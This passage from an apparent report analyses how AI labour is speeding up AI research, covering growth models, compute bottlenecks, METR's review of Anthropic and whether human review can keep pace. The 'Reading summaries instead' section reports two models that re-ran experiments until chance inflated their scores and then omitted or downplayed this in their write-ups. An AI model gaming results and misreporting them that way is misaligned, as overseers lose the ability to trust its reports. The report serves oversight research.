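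The data behind the software estimates are poor, and Ho and Whitfill think they are less reliable than most people in the debate realise. Staff numbers are a crude measure of research input because they barely reflect quality and leave out the outside research that companies draw on. The estimates of efficiency growth are worse. Of the four that Tadepalli combines, one has efficiency growing 3.2-fold a year and another by only about 9%. Used alone, the first would give an *r* of about 1.4 and the second about 0.1.

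The low figure, from Gundlach and colleagues, leaves out improvements that bring larger gains at larger scales of compute. These improvements account for most of the past efficiency gains in their study. They happened while companies were adding compute very quickly, and may be much harder to repeat in a data centre that stays the same size. This is a serious problem for every estimate in the table, since the software loop by definition adds no hardware. Eth and Davidson first put *r* at roughly 1 to 4, then halved both ends of the range largely for this reason.

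Another problem with *S* is that it treats quantity as a substitute for quality. Tadepalli objects that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model separates AI's efficiency from its capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough, because the tasks left to people limit progress if only efficiency improves, and the same AI workforce is spread over more tasks if only capability does.

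Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, where 1 is again the tipping point. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulated combinations of inputs, but he warns against reading that as a probability because the inputs are too uncertain. A firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the simulations.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. For it to do so, they calculate, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. After models had gained 16 points, Anthropic's engineers reported producing four times as much with AI as without it. That comes to about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They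 also think the productivity gain per point has been rising.

Tadepalli's near-even result is consistent with the loop falling short today. He asks what happens in the long run as AI takes over a growing share of the tasks, while Cunningham and colleagues measure the loop with people still doing much of the work.

### Tasks that people still do

Amdahl's law shows how much those people hold things up. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the underlying argument in 1967 about computers that split a job among several processors. If a share *p* of the work gets faster, the overall speed-up is

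**1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)**

where *s*, in this formula only, is how many times faster that share gets. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI does 80 days' worth of the work ten times as fast. Those 80 days shrink to eight, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 days. With *p* = 0.8 and *s* = 10, the speed-up is therefore about 3.6. Making the AI ten times faster again raises it only to 4.8, and no AI, however fast, can raise it above 5.

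Handing more of the work to AI helps more. At *p* = 0.9 and *s* = 10, the speed-up is 5.3. The speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*), so the limit doubles from 5 to 10 when the human share of the work falls from 20% to 10%, and reaches 100 when that share falls to 1%. A modest speed-up over several years is therefore weak evidence that the next few years will be similar. The largest jump could come when AI takes over the last few tasks, which may include choosing what to work on.

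Benjamin Jones (2025) adds the strength of bottlenecks to the two quantities in Amdahl's formula. Amdahl's law assumes the strictest kind, where every task must be done in full and extra work on one can't make up for too little on another. Real research is probably more flexible. A team with unlimited help running experiments might get by with less careful thought about which ones to run. In Tadepalli's model, with 80% of tasks automated and unlimited AI labour, the speed-up is capped at 5 times under the strict rule but about 62 times with the flexibility he thinks most likely. The difference comes from a parameter that nobody has measured well for AI research.

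Similar arithmetic applies to the parts of a model's training. Cunningham and colleagues describe two processes that use compute, only one of which AI is good at improving. If each uses half the compute, reducing one's use to zero only halves the total. Some improvements also have a natural limit. Code that already gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip can at most double in speed. In these cases AI causes a "growth spurt" that ends unless AI learns to improve the other parts too.

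### Can labour replace compute?

Even an all-AI research team needs compute to test its ideas. If compute is fixed while the workforce keeps doubling, more researchers wait for the same machines. Whether this stops the loop depends on how well labour can replace compute, for instance by designing better experiments so that fewer are needed.

Economists measure how easily labour can replace compute with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the outcome depends on whether σ is above or below 1. If σ is above 1, labour can keep replacing compute, and progress accelerates when *r* is above 1, as before. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, and progress could keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, which they consider fairly implausible.

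The ceiling on the speed-up can still be high. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example, equivalent to σ = 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI labour would speed up software progress about 30 times. At that pace, METR's 113-day review would take as long as software progress that would have taken more than nine years at the old rate. But the ceiling is very sensitive to σ. If labour and compute have equal weight in the formula, the ceiling is 32 times at σ = 0.83, but only 4 times at σ = 0.67 and 2 times at σ = 0.5.

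Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and they measured how far the companies shifted from labour to compute. Their first calculation gave σ = 2.58, a value at which labour and compute easily replace each other.

The second calculation assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of compute got cheaper. Yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as if they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour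 can't replace near-frontier experiments at all.

Neither result is convincing. If the first calculation were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely. The second assumes that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. The method uses only changes over time, so a wrong but constant ratio wouldn't affect the result, but the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues, whose group includes Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

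Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find ways around the bottleneck. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same hardware can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small tests, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Whitfill and Wu's second calculation gives less scope for such workarounds, because the gains that reduce the compute needed for an experiment also raise the frontier that experiments have to match, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

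The speed-up therefore depends on whether small experiments can produce the important discoveries. If they can, better software supplies both the workers and the experiments they need. If those discoveries only show up at full scale, fixed compute limits the speed-up. A company could test this by randomly giving some teams more staff and others more compute, though Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive. As a cheap substitute, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

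Data could also become a bottleneck, particularly for tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. AI might then improve quickly at coding and mathematics but slowly elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

### Training time and Ord's correction

Long training runs slow the loop too, but companies could shorten them by using some of each efficiency gain for speed. Eth and Davidson give the example of a company with a two-month run and a 30-fold gain in training efficiency. The company could cut the run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for building a stronger model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

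The philosopher Toby Ord examines this brake more closely in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Ord's starting point is an oddity in the standard growth model. At *r* = 2, the doubling times in the example above shrink so quickly that even infinitely many of them add up to only about 20 months. Software would become infinitely good by a fixed date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Nobody expects that to happen literally. But in the standard model, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity, and Ord shows that this is a product of how the equation is written. (Ord also uses the letter *r*, but for the exponent 1 + λ − β. It passes 1 at the same point as λ/β but is otherwise a different number.)

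A company has to finish a better model before that model can help build the next one, so gains arrive in steps. The standard equation instead treats improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately sped up further work. Ord calls the time from one model to the next the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so there is no singularity, however large the gains are.

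According to Ord, a singularity requires that infinitely many generations of AI fit into a finite time and that their gains add up without limit. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. If AI researchers run on computers whose speed they double in two years, the faster researchers need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take four years in total. But if the time per generation shrinks more slowly, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, and there is no singularity even if each generation is vastly better than the last.

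The size of the gains thus matters much less than earlier models implied. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey, adds that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next generation arrive sooner, and that the growing effort needed to check improvements may slow development.

The correction makes little difference to oversight at first. Suppose that *r* = 2, each generation doubles software once, and no generation can take less than three months. The five doublings then take 6, 4.2, 3, 3 and 3 months, about 19 months in total instead of 17. Oversight that takes 30 months to build is still almost a year late. The correction matters more later, because the pace levels off at one doubling every three months.

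Ord finds it quite plausible that progress will start at the steady pace human researchers can manage, accelerate as AI takes over and generation times fall, then settle at a much faster steady pace once generation times can fall no further. Eventually it would approach some limit and flatten out. Ord stresses that the absence of a singularity doesn't make this path safe. A steady tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress at the human pace into every year.

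It would also be hard to tell, while progress is accelerating, how far the acceleration will go. A few rounds of faster growth are evidence that it will continue, but Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can establish this without strong assumptions about what comes next. Ord therefore suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times. Some popular measures of capability could also mislead. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, could rise to infinity once a model did every task of the tested kind perfectly, even if it still lacked other abilities. Tadepalli's capability estimate relies on this measure.

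### Losing time once or in every round

Suppose that each doubling of software requires a new outside review, and that a review takes four months, slightly longer than METR's 113 days. Before AI labour, a doubling took 12 months, so reviewers finished eight months before the next one. If AI cuts the doubling time to six months and it then stays there, they still finish two months before the next doubling. The speed-up is one-off in this case because people limit it or fixed compute caps it.

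If progress accelerates at *r* = 2, the second doubling takes 4.2 months and the third takes three. From then on, each doubling arrives before reviewers can finish examining the previous one. Even if a minimum generation time holds the pace at three months, reviewers fall another month behind in every round. At *r* = 0.7, doublings instead lengthen to eight and then almost eleven months, so reviewers who can keep up with the first round have more time in each later one.

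A government or auditor can make up for a one-off speed-up by starting earlier or by hiring more people once. If the acceleration continues, they have to shorten the review again for each new generation of models, even though interviewing staff and arguing over the evidence take about as long as before.

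## How much AI has sped up development so far

Growth models cannot measure how much AI labour is speeding up development today. Companies publish relevant figures, mostly about Anthropic, but these measure different things and use different comparisons.

| What it measures | Anthropic in 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | 8 times as much (second quarter) | 2024 |
| Output per researcher, by their own estimate | 4 times as much (March) | working without AI |
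| Share of research and development that AI leads | 26% (August) | under 1% in February |
| Pace of model improvement, by METR's estimate | about 2 times as fast (October) | March 2024 to October 2025 |

Only the last row concerns the acceleration factor *s*, and a gain in one row need not carry over to the next. Writing code is only part of a researcher's job, so writing eight times as much of it doesn't make a researcher eight times as productive. Research also needs compute, so a team that sets up experiments four times as fast may wait longer for compute. An experiment that finishes early may still find nothing that improves the next model.

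### Code output

Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80% of its merged code, counting only lines that reach production. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably a little low, because the company's software fails to credit Claude with some of the lines it wrote, and other programs automatically generate some of the remaining lines.

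Output per engineer is a better measure of speed than Claude's share of the code. If Claude wrote 80% of the code but worked only as fast as the engineers it replaced, the pace would not change. Output per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose more steeply in 2026 as models worked alone for longer.

Anthropic thinks the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since counting lines of code ignores quality. Some of the new code is also work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic says the work would not have happened otherwise, so the fixes were presumably worth less to the company than four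 years of an engineer's time. People also have to review the extra code, and this review has become a bottleneck.

### What researchers say about their own output

Researcher uplift is the ratio of what a researcher produces with AI help to what they would produce without it. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams to estimate their own uplift. The median answer was that they produced around four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

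Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a stricter test. If the uplift were fourfold, Anthropic would be just as happy to give up its AI tools in exchange for staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The author thought it very unlikely that AI was helping this much.

Self-reports of AI speedup have been badly wrong before. In early 2025, METR randomly chose which tasks a group of open-source developers could use AI for. According to METR researcher Thomas Kwa, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. Models have improved greatly since then, and METR can no longer run the same experiment because developers are too reluctant to work without AI. METR still distrusts surveys, and in May 2026 it gave little weight to a staff survey in Anthropic's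 February risk report, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions (METR, 2026).

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal Slack polls from October 2026 in which Anthropic employees voted with emoji on how much the company's most capable internal model sped up their own work. On average, they said it made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

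### From code to research progress

Kwa tried to work out researcher uplift from code output instead of asking people. Suppose code output rises by a factor *M*, and researchers spent a share *c* of their time coding before AI. If AI helps with nothing except code, a standard economic model gives

**researcher uplift = *M*^*c***

With *M* = 8 and *c* = 0.5, the uplift is about 2.8. If AI also makes the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift is about 3.2.

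The model includes an assumption about how easily code can replace other work, such as thinking or writing. Kwa varied this assumption, and the estimated uplift stayed between about 2.75 and 2.9. If code can't easily replace other work, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding more than 20 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code. If code can easily replace other work, they spend most of their time coding, and a fivefold speed-up is enough.

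The result depends much more on *c*. Kwa set it to roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. The formula gives an uplift of 1.9 at *c* = 0.3 and 4.3 at *c* = 0.7.

Applied strictly, Amdahl's law implies that if half the work stays as slow as before, research can at most double in speed and should need at most twice as much code. The amount of code has risen eightfold, so either researchers have found good uses for the extra code, such as trying ideas they would once have skipped, or much of it is surplus.

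Kwa thinks AI probably speeds up throwaway scripts more than important code, which would lower the estimated uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write longer code for the same job. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the true figure is 1.8, near the middle of that range, eight times as many lines amounts to only about 4.4 times as much work, and the uplift falls to around 2. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the rise, because output per person more than tripled between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, when AI was already writing most of the code.

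Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. Others at METR disagree with him, and only Claude had checked the mathematics. The estimate also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that most helps research. Kwa concedes that they might write more code because it has become fun, in which case the extra code would not be evidence of extra research.

A researcher uplift of 2.5 doesn't make research 2.5 times as fast, because research speed also depends on compute. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, in which research speed is proportional to uplift^0.55 × compute^0.45. The table applies this rule to the figures above, with compute held constant.

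| Researcher uplift | Source of the figure | Resulting speed-up of research |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Kwa's central estimate | 1.7 |
| 2.8 | Kwa's simplest model | 1.8 |
| 3.5 | Uplift needed to double the pace | 2.0 |
| 4 | Anthropic's survey in March | 2.1 |
| 12 | Slack polls in October | 3.9 |

In April 2026, Anthropic put the overall speed-up from AI at "well short of" a doubling. Kwa's estimate is consistent with that, but the survey's median is hard to reconcile with it. The Slack polls imply a pace almost four times as fast, which is more than METR found under any assumptions. The employees probably overestimate their own speed, though the exponents are also rough.

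### The share of work that AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a more direct way of tracking AI research automation. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated the tasks on Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale.

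By this measure, the share of the work that Claude led rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. None of the work reached level 5.

The sharp rise exaggerates how suddenly the work changed. A task starts to count towards the 26% when its rating goes from 3 to 4, so a modest improvement across many tasks can raise the total a lot. The ratings may also be biased, because one Claude model judged how much other Claude models had done. Anthropic could test for this by having people rate a sample of the same tasks.

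The share doesn't translate directly into speed either. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, development would be only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also collaborates on most of the other tasks, or smaller, because people still spend time supervising the tasks Claude leads.

### METR's estimate of the pace

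Faster research should eventually make models improve faster. Anthropic cites METR's time horizon, which used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. That would mean models are improving about 1.75 times as fast as before.

Anthropic's own examples don't show an acceleration. Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed 90-minute tasks a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks a year after that. Task length therefore grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, though three models are too few to establish a slowdown.

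METR had much better data from its 11 weeks at Anthropic, including internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models. It did not ask to try those models itself.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8.

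Including newer, unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting acceleration more plausible. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could argue from public models alone that Claude Mythos brought a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. METR dated each internal model from the day most employees could use it, which is also the date that matters for oversight.

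The confidence interval is too narrow because it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not uncertainty from METR's analytical choices. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give results between 1.1 and 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the gap. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the progress since then look too large. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the lower estimate is misleading.

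These differences are large enough to determine whether oversight is ready in time. The table uses the earlier example, in which a dangerous capability is 48 months away at the old pace and the oversight takes 30 months to build.

| METR's estimate | Acceleration factor *s* | Time margin in months |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest result under other assumptions | 1.1 | 14 |
| All developers included | 1.4 | 4 |
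| Bottom of the confidence interval | 1.5 | 2 |
| Main result | 1.9 | −5 |
| Top of the confidence interval | 2.8 | −13 |
| Highest result under other assumptions | 2.9 | −13 |

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. The index was only part of their reason, and most of the rest is confidential. Mowshowitz reports that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

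### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic removed evidence from the assessment, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

That is a reasonable motive, since publishing recipes for faster research would itself shorten the time available for oversight. But the redactions cover the most important part of the argument. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Whether the speed-up is one-off or compounding depends on whether such a bottleneck exists, and readers have to take METR's word on that.

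Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the question either. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

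The assessment had other limits besides the redactions. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticizes redactions.

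Anthropic's public statements have also been more reassuring than its private ones. In its August risk report, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, so they no longer registered improvement. In the private version, which METR read, the company put its central estimate of the speedup just below 2 and said that a higher figure than 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

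### What caused the acceleration

Development can speed up for reasons other than AI. METR's best guess is that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but it calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

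METR's doubling and Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" can both be right. METR compares the current pace with the past, whereas Anthropic's August statement compares it with what the pace would be without AI. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Kwa's central estimate also implies 1.7, but all three figures are too rough for the match to mean much.

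Anthropic's own rules also depend on whether AI caused the speedup. Based on METR's public findings, Cotra (2026) judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress.

The best reason to doubt that AI's help explains faster progress is that progress had already sped up once before AI was much help to researchers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress and tested how well each curve predicted later models' results. Progress had clearly accelerated on three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index.

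Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump when they arrived in 2024, and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the rest. At about the same time, companies used more compute for each answer and relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Epoch AI could not separate the effects of these changes.

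The forum commenter popst argues that something other than AI coding tools must have started the acceleration, because the index sped up at least 18 months before those tools were good enough to help researchers. Popst suspects that companies were scaling up expensive new training methods from a very low base, which would make the acceleration temporary. A company can increase its spending on reinforcement learning tenfold while that spending is small, but it can't repeat the increase many times.

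METR's findings answer part of this objection. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, though the data for each kind of training isn't public. It also agrees that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Even if AI did not start the acceleration, it could still be the main thing sustaining it a year later.

METR's comparison is also harder to interpret because reasoning models arrived during its baseline period. The slower months before they arrived lower the baseline rate, which makes the later pace look faster by comparison, while the jump they brought raises it and has the opposite effect. METR notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, so the baseline rate may be too low.

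In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more out of the same compute, had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates of its training compute have typically been too high. Outsiders who relied on those estimates would have credited compute with gains that came from better methods.

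A METR staff member drew a similar conclusion after OpenAI published data on its own training. He called gains in compute efficiency a very large part of the acceleration (comment in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

This makes a large role for AI more plausible, since AI could speed up the search for better methods, but it doesn't show that AI has done so. People were finding better methods for years before AI could help, and a company that hires more researchers should find more. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Kwa estimates that compute triples each year. By Greenblatt's rule, that growth alone would make research about 1.6 times as fast each year as the year before if ideas did not get harder to find.

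A company could measure AI's contribution more directly by giving randomly chosen teams an older model for a few months and comparing how much each team's methods improved. Developers' reluctance to work without AI would be less of a problem if they only had to give up the newest model. But a company competing with others has little reason to slow down some of its teams.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

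Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

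If the report is accurate, a company can have AI do most of its coding without getting better models any sooner, so the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the time available for oversight. Google may have automated less of its research than Anthropic, but the published figures can't establish that, because Google's 88% covers code changes and Anthropic's 26% covers research and development tasks of every kind.

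Google DeepMind's position has since become less clear. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the company, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI helping to build its successors, which is much weaker than full recursive self-improvement.

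The interview and the October report don't necessarily conflict. If ideas get harder to find, a company needs more and more research labour just to maintain its pace. AI could supply that labour and be a major factor in every new model while the index rises no faster than before. AI's contribution may also have grown between October and late November, or one of the accounts may be wrong. No outside team has examined Google's data as METR examined Anthropic's, so there is no good way to choose between these explanations.

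In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss for models going back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first phase of training. It has fallen over time at both companies.

Loss has an advantage over benchmarks because it doesn't depend on which tasks a company has trained its models to do well. But it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, which Epoch AI thinks may account for much of the recent acceleration. Two companies' models could have the same loss while one company's models improved much faster at coding. A falling loss also doesn't show whether people or AI found the better methods.

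The evidence for a doubling therefore comes from one company. METR's figure of 1.4 isn't evidence of a doubling across the industry, because it may partly reflect how the index handles Anthropic's older models. The acceleration Epoch AI reported involved several developers, but most of it happened too early for AI labour to have caused it.

### Tasks without a clear answer

METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right. Most other evidence for acceleration also comes from such tasks. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, which consist largely of programming and mathematics. Companies have worked hard to improve their models in both fields, which are ideal for reinforcement learning because software can check the answers automatically.

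Epoch AI's fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed progress along a single straight line, with no acceleration. In WeirdML, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Recent training has not focused on such restricted conditions, which may be why progress there did not speed up. The result is weak evidence, because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

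Models have become much better at a task with a fixed goal in one of Anthropic's internal tests. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs have not become 52 times as fast.

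Progress on open-ended work is harder to judge. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. However, another Claude model judged success, and people still chose what to work on. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on open-ended research. Those agents did less well, managing the engineering but not the research itself.

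Measurement is also getting harder as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this is true of the skills AI research requires. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated too. If a benchmark has few hard tasks left, a model can improve a great deal while its score barely changes, so the index could miss a further acceleration.

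A speed-up limited to tasks with checkable results would still be a problem for oversight, because models can develop some dangerous capabilities through such tasks. An attempt to break into a computer system, for example, either works or fails, so a model can practise hacking much as it practises coding. Deciding whether a model is safe to use takes judgement, and AI may be slower to help with that than with hacking.

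## Whether review and testing can keep up

AI can write a code change or run an experiment in minutes, but a person still needs about as long as before to understand the result. When a company's models produce work faster than its staff can read it, the staff have to hold the work until they can read it, read only a sample, read summaries, or have AI do some of the reviewing.

### How a backlog grows

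As an illustration, suppose a company's reviewers can read 100 pieces of work a month. The company's output starts at 100 pieces a month and grows by 10% a month as AI does more of the work, so it roughly triples in a year.

| Month | Pieces produced that month | Unread backlog | Wait for a new piece (months) | Share read if reviewers sample instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 133 | 64 | 0.6 | 75% |
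| 6 | 177 | 249 | 2.5 | 56% |
| 9 | 236 | 594 | 5.9 | 42% |
| 12 | 314 | 1,152 | 11.5 | 32% |

If the company had hired twice as many reviewers from the start, it would have no backlog until the eighth month, but then one would build up in the same way.

If a company makes work wait for review, it keeps unreviewed work out of the next model. Waiting also slows development, which lowers the acceleration factor *s* and gives everyone outside the company more time. But the company loses much of the speed it wanted from AI, and its competitors may be less willing to wait.

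Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as its engineers merged more code, and the company says its staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than they can pursue. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model searched important software for security flaws. It found more than 10,000 serious ones in the first weeks, and fixing them became the bottleneck.

Sampling is good at catching common flaws but often misses rare ones. In month 12 of the invented example, reviewers read 32% of the work. If the same flaw appears in ten pieces, they have about a 98% chance of reading at least one of them. If it appears in only one piece, their chance is 32%. Even a single flaw can be serious if it is in the code that trains or monitors a model. Reviewers can improve their odds by reading the riskiest work first, if they can tell which work is risky without reading it.

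### Reading summaries instead

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how much text automated AI research might produce. Ten thousand AIs doing research, each writing about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time could read about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of that output. If the number of AIs doing research grew with the world's AI computing capacity, which Lermen takes to be increasing 3.3-fold a year, the share those thousand people could read would fall to about a millionth in four years.

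These figures overstate the problem, because most of those tokens would be scratch work that reviewers would not need to read. But even if only one token in a thousand mattered, the thousand readers would still have about ten times as much text as they could manage. They would need summaries, which AI would probably have to write.

AI summaries of AI research can be misleading. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new training method. The goal was to match the gain from a method in a recent paper that neither model had seen. Fable 5 achieved no improvement, and Sol achieved at most 15% of the gain once the testers accounted for how slow its method was.

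The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described supposedly new mechanisms at length without making clear that they did little or already existed. Little of this was strictly false, so a reviewer who checked only for false statements could have passed it. The testers had to check every result themselves. This was a single task, but it is the kind a company would want to delegate.

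People also tend to check less once a system has been right a few times. Lermen cites research that found this with older kinds of automation, and expects the effect to be stronger for AI research because the work is hard to spot-check. This drop in checking would be hard to notice from a company's own figures. Anthropic reports that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less and less often, which it attributes to better work by Claude. That explanation is probably right, but the trend would look the same if staff had stopped checking carefully.

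### Automated code review

A Claude model now checks proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase for bugs and security flaws before anyone merges them. Anthropic ran the reviewer on old changes and found that, if Claude had reviewed every change, about a third of the bugs that later led to incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site, would never have reached users.

Finding a third of these bugs is better than it sounds, because Anthropic's engineers had missed all of them. The reviewer could also read every change, which people were struggling to do.

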